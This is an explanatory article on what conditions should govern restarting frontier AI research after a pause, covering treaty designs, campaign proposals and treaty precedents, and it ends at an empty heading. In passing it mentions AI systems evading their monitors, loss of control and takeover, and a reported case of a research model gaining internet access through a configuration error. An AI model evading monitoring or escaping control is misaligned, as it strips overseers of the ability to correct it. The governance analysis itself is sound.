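# Conditions for restarting frontier AI research after a pause

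## What is a restart of frontier AI research, and why attach conditions to it?

A restart of frontier AI research is the resumption, in full or in steps, of work that a pause had stopped. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the work of building more capable ones. A pause is any halt to some or all of that work, by one company or by agreement among states, that is intended to be temporary. In March 2023, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It is harder to decide what conditions should be met before work resumes. Finke (2026) observed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that this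 question had received little attention, since early writers concentrated on the limits themselves.

Much of the worry behind these proposals concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Developers make AI more capable partly by using more compute, the computing power needed to train and run it, and a compute limit caps how much they may use. Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend; the word also covers research toward that goal. A capable system that isn't aligned could cause a loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing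 the research on their successors. It matters for restarts because it could leave people very little time to notice a mistake.

### Four kinds of pause

The word "pause" covers at least four different things, and a restart means something different after each of them.

When one company stops a training run, restarting it is an internal decision about a single project, because the company's managers both set the terms and judge whether they have been met. The rest of the industry keeps working in the meantime, so a company that restarts is also trying to catch up. Every week of holding back gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

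A national moratorium stops every developer in one country. A restart is then a legal act (a repeal, an expiry date or a licence from an agency), and the officials responsible will consider progress abroad as well as the safety evidence. Finke estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by around seven months, which would be a short moratorium. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that limits inside the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That would ease the problem, but a government could still feel obliged to restart because a rival had caught up, whatever its own scientists thought.

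Research never fully stops under an international compute limit. Finke imagines the NATO states and China agreeing to cap the compute that anyone may use to train an AI. Models below the cap would keep improving through better data and algorithms. A restart then means raising the cap, probably several times, and it has no single date. Finke calls a condition that triggers an increase a "relaxation condition" and one that ends the agreement a "termination condition." The two can overlap, because raising the cap until it constrains nobody effectively ends the agreement.

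The broadest version of a pause is a full halt to frontier research. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has "justified confidence" that it can proceed without catastrophe. They think this could take decades. After a break that long, a restart would be more like founding a field than resuming a project. Barnett and Scher leave the form of a restart open but mention a single international laboratory modeled on CERN as one possibility. A proposal that Nautilus described in November 2026 falls between a full halt and a compute limit. For about ten years, factories would make only chips that run existing models and are of no practical use for training new ones. Restarting would then require someone to manufacture training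 chips again, which would take time.

None of these requires switching off the products people already have. Rodriguez notes that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, the public could still use today's chatbots exactly as before. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, relies on the same point. It proposes a temporary American and Chinese pause, which Semafor described in July 2026 as stopping frontier development for a couple of years while existing systems keep producing economic growth.

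Pacing is related to pausing and often confused with it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as speeding up development when security and resilience are good and slowing it when institutions cannot keep up. One pacing tool is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. This is a small-scale pause and restart in which the only condition for restarting is that 14 days have passed.

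By early December 2026, companies had paused and resumed some training, and no binding international halt existed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October. Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model (the first, long stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*,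 the US Treasury Secretary said the dialogue aimed to avoid misunderstandings, share testing practices, keep human judgment in control and set up a channel for serious incidents. These aims did not include a limit on development. President Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* records, while one member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence.

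### The argument for conditions

Writers on the subject seldom set out the case for attaching conditions to a restart in full. It can take this form:

- Premise 1: Some failures of advanced AI would be irreversible.
- Premise 2: A pause lowers the risk of such a failure only if something changes while the pause lasts.
- Premise 3: A pause without a stated exit either lapses under pressure or never ends.
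- Conclusion: Whoever proposes a pause should state what has to change before the work resumes.

Irreversibility matters because it rules out the usual remedy for an accident, which is to learn from it and do better next time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, classifies incidents by whether control can be regained at extreme cost or cannot be regained at all. The cases where it cannot be regained range from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity. They would last indefinitely, though they need not end in extinction.

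This argument assumes only a real chance of one failure that nobody could repair. The best-known objection is to a stronger claim. Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, dismiss the notion that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. To reject the weaker premise, an opponent would have to say either that people could always win back control or that the chance of an irreparable failure is negligible.

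Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a better objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He accepts that developers could lose control of a model, but holds that the risk depends on how they build models and can be made "very small" with the right choices. He considers a pause undesirable as well as infeasible because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was not possible. His objection is to the need for a general pause, and it does not undermine the case for attaching conditions to a restart. Anthropic put off its own pretraining run because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, which is in effect a loosely worded restart condition.

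Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety will take. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require negotiating with China. Much of the dispute over pausing depends on this estimate. Careful companies might solve alignment within their existing lead if a confident solution is a year or two away, but not if it is decades away.

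People who otherwise disagree support the premise about change during a pause. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. That is probably a slight underestimate, but the delay is so short that its value depends on how Anthropic uses the six weeks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a much larger measure. It estimates that a 15 per cent cap on the compute going into more capable models, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. It considers a year most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and calls for governments to use the time to build a more durable regime. These figures are rough and come from the group's own modelling, so they support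 only the rough conclusion that delay alone achieves little.

A pause could also change the situation for the worse. Leicht thinks that halting progress and then resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder. One way this could happen is a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates during the pause and progress then jumps. The premise that a pause changes the situation can therefore also support arguments against pausing.

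This argument strictly holds only for pauses that end, though. A permanent ban would keep the risk down for as long as it held, even if nobody learned anything in the meantime, so people who would never restart research can reject the argument. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre as thinking that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability. Someone with that view would consider a permanent halt a success. They would have no use for a relaxation condition and good reason to distrust one, since AI companies would work hard to meet it whether or not the danger had passed.

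The claim that a pause with no stated exit will either lapse or go on forever is false as a general law. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with particular criteria for ending the whole treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has unlimited duration and 189 parties, and no party has used its withdrawal clause, though some have accused others of cheating. The claim is more plausible for AI, because governments expect large economic gains from going ahead, and few expected such gains from biological weapons. It is easy to imagine a company letting a pause lapse under the commercial pressure that Rodriguez describes. Finke argues that a government becomes more likely to violate an agreement if its view of AI has changed and it sees no legitimate way out. He also expects some parties to try to keep limits in place after safe development has become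 possible.

A fixed date is another way to define when a pause ends, but the date will arrive whether or not anyone has made progress. A date alone therefore gives no assurance that the pause has reduced the risk that justified it.

A restart can also happen without any improvement in the safety of AI systems. Finke distinguishes leaving an agreement because it has achieved its purpose from leaving because a signatory wants to go anyway. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard for a deal with China. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

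Supporters of a global pause have argued over a similar worry. The blogger Scott Alexander objects to demands that companies and countries stop alone "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) answers that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz gives a reason to stop but leaves open Alexander's question about what happens afterward.

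### Plan, rehearsal and safety case

Suppose that a pause has conditions. Three quite different things might be among them, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

A transition plan is a written account of how people will move from today's AI to superhuman AI, with stages, decision points and rules for stopping. For example, it might allow AI systems to work on their successors only under human review, and require all such work to stop if a system evades its monitors. Barnett and Scher say that earlier accounts of how the world might handle advanced AI are often vague, and write that "the world is in need of detailed plans that might actually work".

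A rehearsal is meant to find where a plan fails. In a war game, people play the company, the regulator and the rival government, and an umpire announces that a system has evaded its monitors on the morning a competitor launches a better model. The company's players may insist that it was a false alarm, and the group may then discover that the plan gives nobody the authority to decide. A cheaper method is scenario scrutiny, in which an author writes out step by step a plausible future where the policy works and notes where the story stops being believable. *AI 2040: Plan A* is well suited to this method. Semafor's reviewer thought it read a bit like a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside, and such complaints help identify which step needs work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking to VOA about military AI, saw a lack of concrete scenarios for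 how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and wanted people to work through them before the lack of preparation caused harm.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system or an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. In the same example, it would have to show how often the monitors catch a system that tries to evade them, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither a plan nor a war game can replace a safety case. A plan may have sensible stages but rely on a monitor that does not work, and a war game may go smoothly only because the umpire assumed that the monitor worked. A sound safety case for one model also does not settle what to do when the next model is ready.

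Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases are currently a sound basis for deciding whether development may continue. Under the scheme he criticises, a company must halt development unless it persuades outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. But nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would make unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval. His objection to using safety cases now, while development continues, has less force against requiring one at the end of a long pause, provided that researchers had used the pause to find out what a convincing case would look like.

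## Which conditions have been proposed?

Campaigners, researchers and treaty drafters have written at least seven conditions for a restart since 2023. Most fit into a sentence, which makes them easy to sign. But whoever eventually applies a condition would need to know what observation shows that it holds, who should make that observation, and whether the condition could hold while the danger remained. The last question matters a great deal if AI companies work to satisfy the letter of a condition, as Finke expects, because they will find any gap between its wording and the danger.

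### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Because six months was only a minimum, the more important condition was what should happen during the pause. AI laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Juries in criminal trials apply that standard to past events, after hearing both sides. Under the letter's proposal, independent outside experts would apply it, but the letter did not specify who would choose them. No such pause followed, so the standard was never applied.

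*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a treaty drafted by November 2023, cites an earlier proposal to restrict "godlike AI systems" until "experts and policymakers are confident" that people can develop and deploy them safely. This condition doesn't specify what happens if only one of the two groups is confident. Confidence is also hard to observe except by asking people about it, and people under pressure may report more than they have.

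Finke cites Anthony Aguirre as opposing certain levels of AI capability permanently. But in *Close the Gates* (2023), Aguirre wrote that humanity could still choose to build superhuman systems later if some benefits required them, provided that it did so "deliberately, carefully, and as a species". Humanity has no procedure for making such a choice collectively.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed in October 2024 that nobody be allowed to train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety "can be guaranteed". Even a safe system would need "strong democratic control". An international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve new training runs above a certain size. If the alignment problem turned out to have no solution, PauseAI would never allow the training.

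Taken literally, a guarantee of safety is the only condition discussed here that could not be met while the danger remained. But nobody knows how to give one, and Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable. An agency that took the word literally might never approve anything. Otherwise, it would have to decide for itself how much risk a "guarantee" allows. A more recent account of the group's goal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, sets a less strict condition of no superintelligence "until or unless we know how to keep them safe and under control". That standard is probably easier to reach, but it is also easier to satisfy by mistake, because people can wrongly believe that they know how to do this.

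It is also unclear what would count as democratic control. PauseAI considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control. In *Pause World*, Elmore imagines the United Nations overseeing a treaty, but also thinks that a treaty between only the United States and China would improve on the present because it would represent more of the world's people. These two arrangements would be democratic to very different degrees, and China's government does not face competitive elections. Democratic control also would not make a system safe, since a parliament might have complete authority over an AI company that could not control its own AI. This is presumably why PauseAI asks for safety as well as democratic control.

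### Justified confidence

Barnett and Scher included a "justified confidence" test in their May 2025 research agenda, but worded it in two ways. In their summary, "the field" must reach that confidence before the halt ends, while in their later discussion of a long moratorium, "humanity" must. A research agenda doesn't need to be as precise as a treaty, but the difference matters because AI researchers could easily become confident decades before the public did.

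The word "justified" is an improvement on the 2023 treaty proposal because it excludes confidence that comes from commercial pressure or wishful thinking. If the evidence supports the confidence, the remaining danger is probably small, though a well-supported belief can still be false. However, someone has to decide what counts as a justification. Barnett and Scher themselves write that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for confidently solving the known safety problems. Until it has one, nobody can list the observations that would meet their test. They accept that the halt might therefore have to last for centuries.

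Another proposal is that future AI systems could help during the moratorium if people had strong reasons to trust them. The moratorium exists because people lack such reasons, so this looks circular unless weaker systems that researchers understand well do the work. People would first need strong reasons to trust those systems too.

### Scientific consensus

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, as well as "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter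 65*.

The signatories seem to disagree about what would justify lifting the prohibition. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, said that researchers must find out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse. That standard could take decades to reach. Stuart Russell, another AI scientist, described the Statement as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures, and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". His standard sounds closer to what regulators already require of other dangerous technologies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and may not want a restart under any standard. All three could sign because the Statement's wording is compatible with each position. This surely helped the coalition, but the disagreement would return if somebody proposed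 lifting the prohibition.

If restarting research depends on broad scientific consensus, an official has to decide whose agreement counts, even if "broad" is defined as 90 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives rough head-counts for three possible groups, though for a different purpose, the monitoring of banned research: hundreds of people critical to frontier development, around 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, and about 70,000 attendees at the top AI conferences.

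If the electorate is the 5,000 company researchers, 4,500 of them (90 per cent) can declare a consensus. Those 4,500 have the most direct knowledge of the systems and the most to gain from a restart, but would make up only 6.4 per cent of the conference attendees. If the electorate is the 70,000 attendees, and all the company researchers are among them, the vote could pass with nearly 93 per cent in favour even if all the company researchers objected. The same threshold could therefore let company researchers decide alone or allow them to be overruled, depending on who votes. A panel restricted to alignment researchers would avoid this problem but would consist largely of people who chose the field because they were worried.

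Whether a consensus exists depends as much on the question asked as on who is asked. Roussel and colleagues cite data from over 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51.4 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The range probably reflects differences in how the surveys worded the question. Between 48.6 and 62 per cent therefore saw a lower chance. If "safely" meant a chance of disaster below 10 per cent, and "broad consensus" meant a simple majority, the condition may already have been met before anyone signed the Statement. Hardly any of the signatories would accept that, and Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. The researchers were also judging how AI would turn out in general, not whether a particular project was safe, so the figures only illustrate how much depends on the choice of question.

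Finke suggests surveying experts in the United States and China on what the risks are and how best to address them. He expects that a survey now would find many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. They might, but researchers could just as well agree that nobody should proceed.

A long pause would also change the pool of experts. If a treaty bans frontier research, many of its researchers will move to other work, and students will stop training for it. After twenty years, the remaining experts might be mainly those whose jobs depend on the pause. An agreement could reduce these problems by specifying the experts, the question and the threshold in advance. For example, it could require 90 per cent of a named panel without financial interests to put the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent, though the whole panel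 could still be wrong.

### Public consent

Strong public buy-in looks easier to observe, since pollsters can ask people. Hardin reports a national American poll, released with the Statement, in which 64 per cent wanted nobody to develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In the same poll, 73 per cent supported robust regulation and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Hardin's announcement gives no sample size or interview dates. The Institute was also campaigning on the issue it polled about, which is a reason for some caution. However, a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64 per cent figure, according to Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Institute.

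Roussel and colleagues paraphrase the poll result as support for waiting until superintelligence is "demonstrably safe and controllable", which is a different test from agreement among scientists. Scientists could agree without demonstrating anything, and a company could stage an impressive demonstration that left most scientists unconvinced. Respondents may not care about the difference, but anyone using the poll to decide on a restart would have to take it into account.

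Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, went further and said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to be the share of respondents who did not choose the status quo. That would include people who want fast development with modest regulation, and people with no opinion.

Earlier polls measured concern about AI and support for a pause. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. About 60 per cent supported the six-month pause. According to PauseAI, between 64 and 69 per cent of Americans support a pause.

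These polls measured support for stopping or regulating AI, or worry about the technology. None of them measured whether people would accept a restart once scientists were satisfied, and that can't be inferred from the results. Someone might want to wait for scientific agreement and still oppose a restart afterwards because of unemployment or distrust of the companies. It is also unclear whose consent counts. Superintelligence would affect everyone, but Finke notes that polling on limits to AI is sparse outside a few countries such as the United States and Britain.

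Public consent is better understood as a condition of legitimacy than of safety. Requiring it would stop a small group from imposing a risk on everyone else, which is valuable even if consent doesn't show how large the risk is. The public could consent while the danger remained, because people can be wrong and companies can pay for persuasion.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Barnett, published the fullest list of conditions in November 2025. They write that the conditions for lifting restrictions "may include" a research field with "a years-long track record" of solving alignment problems, an "established consensus" on methods for aligning superintelligence, "strong misuse and proliferation controls", and a globally monitored development project that "proceeds with due caution". World leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the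 concentration of power.

Of the proposed conditions, the track record is the easiest to observe. Researchers could publish a problem, others could attempt it, and an outsider could count the successes years later. But Scher and colleagues give a reason it might mislead. Today's systems are too weak to take over, so researchers can make a mistake and try again. Above some level of capability they no longer can, and an alignment method that worked on weaker systems must work the first time. The whole track record would come from the weaker systems, so a field could have an excellent record and still fail once failure is irreversible.

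Controls on misuse and proliferation are easier to test, because inspectors can hire people to try to steal a model or extract dangerous help from it. But these controls don't address the danger that a model may pursue goals of its own, even when it is perfectly guarded and only authorised people can use it.

If the global project must exist and operate cautiously before the restrictions end, then some frontier work has to restart before the conditions for a restart are met. Barnett and Scher treat such a project as an exception during a moratorium and ask what would make the exception safe, which is the original question on a smaller scale. A small, closely watched restart could be a sensible way to begin, but the project would need its own condition for starting, which "due caution" does not provide.

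The draft treaty's article on duration contains none of these conditions. It gives the agreement "unlimited duration" and lets a state withdraw at 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The treaty also provides for a review conference every three years. Short of withdrawal, changing the terms requires consensus on an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Legally, then, research could restart if the two countries agreed, whether because scientists had solved alignment or because both governments had decided that the money was worth the risk.

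In the 2026 conference version of the proposal, Scher and colleagues added a passage saying that it may not be practical to keep the agreement in place for as long as necessary. Leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise says that a monitoring regime can't last forever and that people will need "some other off-ramp". One possibility it raises is making humans smarter, so that they have a better chance of solving alignment. If monitoring does stop working, the decision about whether to restart may come before anyone has met the listed conditions.

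### Conditions for stopping

Some people have said more about when to stop than about when to start again. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes the Existential Risk Observatory's proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which countries would pause when AI safety institutes find that the risks "have become unacceptable". Dario Amodei gave a similar condition when he stated that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible, though in that case the company itself would make the judgment.

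If these conditions were reversed, so that work resumed when the institutes found the risk acceptable again, the institutes would have to make a much harder judgment. One clear case of a model escaping its developers' control might be enough to show that the risk is unacceptable. To show that it is acceptable, the institutes would have to rule out dangerous behaviours they had not seen as well as those they had.

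### A war-gamed plan

The remaining condition is a rehearsed plan. *Architects of Our Own Demise*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, calls for stopping AI development, destroying the hardware, and dismantling the chip supply chain that makes experiments possible at the exaflop scale (a billion billion calculations per second). It would allow research at that scale to restart only with a plan for "landing" the transition to superhuman AI. The plan should have "more attention put into it than any military plan" in human history and be "thoroughly war-gamed".

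*Architects of Our Own Demise* calls for a war-gamed restart. Its author says they used to think elites were wise and had a plan for everything, until the haphazard response to covid changed their mind. The complaint about planning is at least as old as the first campaign for a pause. An essay that TIME published on 29 March 2023 stated, "There is no plan." The demand for war-gaming may also be older, since armies have long tested their plans this way.

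An outsider could easily verify that a plan exists and that people have rehearsed it in war games. It would be harder to verify how much attention the plan has received. Hours of staff time would be a crude measure, because a government could reach any total by assigning more staff to a bad plan. The essay also doesn't specify who would run the games or whether the plan has to succeed in them, so a plan that failed every exercise would arguably qualify. The demand makes more sense alongside a technical condition, since a war game cannot show that the technical safeguards work. Scientists might agree that they can build a system safely in a well-run laboratory while governments still have no idea what to do when a rival starts building one unsafely.

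| Proposal | Condition | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months, and protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Who chooses the outside experts; how much doubt is reasonable |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, November 2023 | "Experts and policymakers are confident" of safety | Which experts; what happens if the two groups disagree |
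| PauseAI, October 2024 | Safety "can be guaranteed", with "strong democratic control" | What counts as a guarantee; which voters or governments have control |
| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | "Justified confidence" that there will be no catastrophe | Whether researchers or humanity must have it; what evidence justifies it |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | "Broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in" | Which scientists, what share and what question; which public |
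| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Track record and consensus on alignment, misuse controls, a monitored global project | Whether all are required; how success on weaker systems carries over |
| *Architects of Our Own Demise* | A "thoroughly war-gamed" plan for the transition | Who runs the games; whether the plan must pass them |

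## How could an agreement say when its limits are lifted, and who would decide?

An agreement to limit AI needs a rule for loosening its limits and someone to apply it. Most proposals since 2023 address this with a phrase that specifies neither. Finke gives the fullest treatment of the rule so far and partly answers who should apply it.

His example is a compute limit that the signatories raise in steps. He assumes that no signatory can switch off another's AI infrastructure, so a great power stays in the agreement mainly because cheating would damage its reputation. He also assumes that some states outside the agreement have a smaller but real capacity to build frontier AI. A government that nobody can force to comply will stay only if it wants to, and it will want to leave if an outsider is catching up.

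### Four tests

Finke uses four tests to judge a condition:

- Accuracy: the condition holds only if the danger has really fallen, even when interested parties try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability: everybody can tell when the condition holds, and all the signatories trust the evidence.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI has a plausible legal way out.
- Precedent: earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

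The more closely a condition for lifting limits tracks safety, the harder it usually is to verify. A fixed date is easy to check but unrelated to safety. Progress in alignment research matters a great deal, but experts could argue about it for years.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order depends on what governments believe when they sign. He supposes they would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect it to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. Both beliefs favour accuracy, because governments that fear AI will accept intrusive inspections and unfamiliar rules, as they did for nuclear material, and those that expect large gains will want to know when it is safe to pursue them. However, Scher and colleagues write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree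 to a halt. If governments signed with weaker beliefs than Finke supposes, sovereignty could easily come first, and conditions that track the danger poorly would look more attractive.

### Seven kinds of condition

Finke sorts the possible conditions into seven kinds and grades them. The table gives his grades, with the test he considers most important on the left.

| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
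|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deference to a later specification | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

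An agreement with no relaxation condition could still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for agreements between states, the parties can terminate a treaty if all of them consent. A party may also be able to leave if circumstances have changed in a way that nobody foresaw and that transforms its obligations. Finke thinks this might apply if an outside state gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. The way to game such an agreement is to hold out. One government could withhold its consent long after the danger had passed, because the limits hurt its rivals or because it wanted something in return. (Finke's grade for precedent is uncertain here, since his table gives it as medium and his discussion as low.)

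With a fixed time limit, the agreement expires on a set date unless the signatories vote to extend it. This is simple and familiar, and Finke suggests it as a stopgap until people work out something better. But a company that expects the vote to fail can spend the last years of the agreement buying chips and preparing a training run for the day the limits end. Negotiators could respond by restricting preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know when to apply pressure.

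Many treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. To decide how much notice a departing state should give, Finke imagines an outsider that has obtained enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which should let the signatories stay ahead. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study he cites. The clause is weak because each government decides for itself what counts as extraordinary. A government could even help cause the event, for example by letting chips reach a friendly country outside the agreement and then citing that country's new data centre.

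Finke uses "preparedness" to mean everything that lowers the risk from AI, from alignment research to a society's ability to cope with cyberattacks and job losses. It is the only kind of condition he rates high for accuracy, but he can't yet recommend a specific version. Besides provable guarantees, one option is to require a system that stays harmless when people attack it. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful answers from a protected model. No tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions, though they got them for many. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Developers could therefore game this condition by choosing the testers or stopping the test early. Another option is to require that researchers can explain a model's outputs completely in terms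 of features they understand, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an explanation is complete. An agreement could also require governments to file plans for handling unemployment and international tension. That would be easy to verify, but governments could easily meet the requirement with bad plans.

Because preparedness is so hard to specify, an agreement could set up a body to write the conditions later. The body could first observe how safety research goes under the limits, then decide what to require. Finke does not grade this option on accuracy or verifiability, since both depend on the conditions the body writes. Anyone who wanted a particular outcome would therefore try to control who sits on the body or how quickly it works.

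Another possible condition is a period without AI-related incidents. There would still be incidents to count, because companies would presumably go on deploying systems at least as powerful as today's. According to Finke, one database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. An opponent of a restart could cause incidents on purpose, and a company that wanted a restart could hide them. Finke's medium grade for accuracy seems generous. He acknowledges that a good record under the limits may be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

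The last kind of condition requires the signatories to create a single global AI project, which would remove the race between companies and let the project's managers spend more time on safety. It is easy to check whether the project exists. But it might become powerful compared with any one member state, so Finke doubts that many governments would want to create it. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in place by staying out.

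As a rough check, one can score a low grade as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and weight the tests 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points, and the absence of incidents comes second with 21. The totals should not be trusted much, because the weights are arbitrary and a condition like the absence of incidents can score well overall without measuring the danger.

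### How earlier treaties ended

None of the eight treaty regimes in Finke's survey has criteria for ending once it has succeeded. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave while the problem remains.

START, the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear forces, had a 15-year term, could be extended by five years, and allowed withdrawal with six months' notice. A later treaty, New START, had a ten-year term, which the United States and Russia extended by five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). It ended because its term ran out while relations between the two governments were poor, not because anyone had decided that nuclear weapons were no longer dangerous.

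The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, turned out differently. Its initial term was 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed term. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Finke gives the notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three. Many other parties do not accept that North Korea's withdrawal was valid, so even with an exit clause, states can evidently disagree for decades about whether one of them has left.

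Finke also misdates Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. He gives the treaty a minimum term of about 14 years but says that Japan gave notice at the end of a "24-year period". Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Both this treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because a major power no longer wanted the limits. The United States left the latter in 2002, arguing that it hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states.

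The closest precedent for leaving the hardest terms until later is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Governments weren't yet sure which emissions to restrict, so they committed themselves to research and put off binding limits. The Montreal Protocol set those limits two years later, and no state has withdrawn from either agreement. Finke would reverse the order for AI, with governments imposing limits first and working out later how to relax them, because AI moves so much faster than ozone depletion. This changes who benefits from delay, since emissions continued during the ozone talks, whereas Finke's limits would stay in force during negotiations. If those negotiations failed, the agreement's expiry clause would determine what happens next.

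### Who gains from a deadlock?

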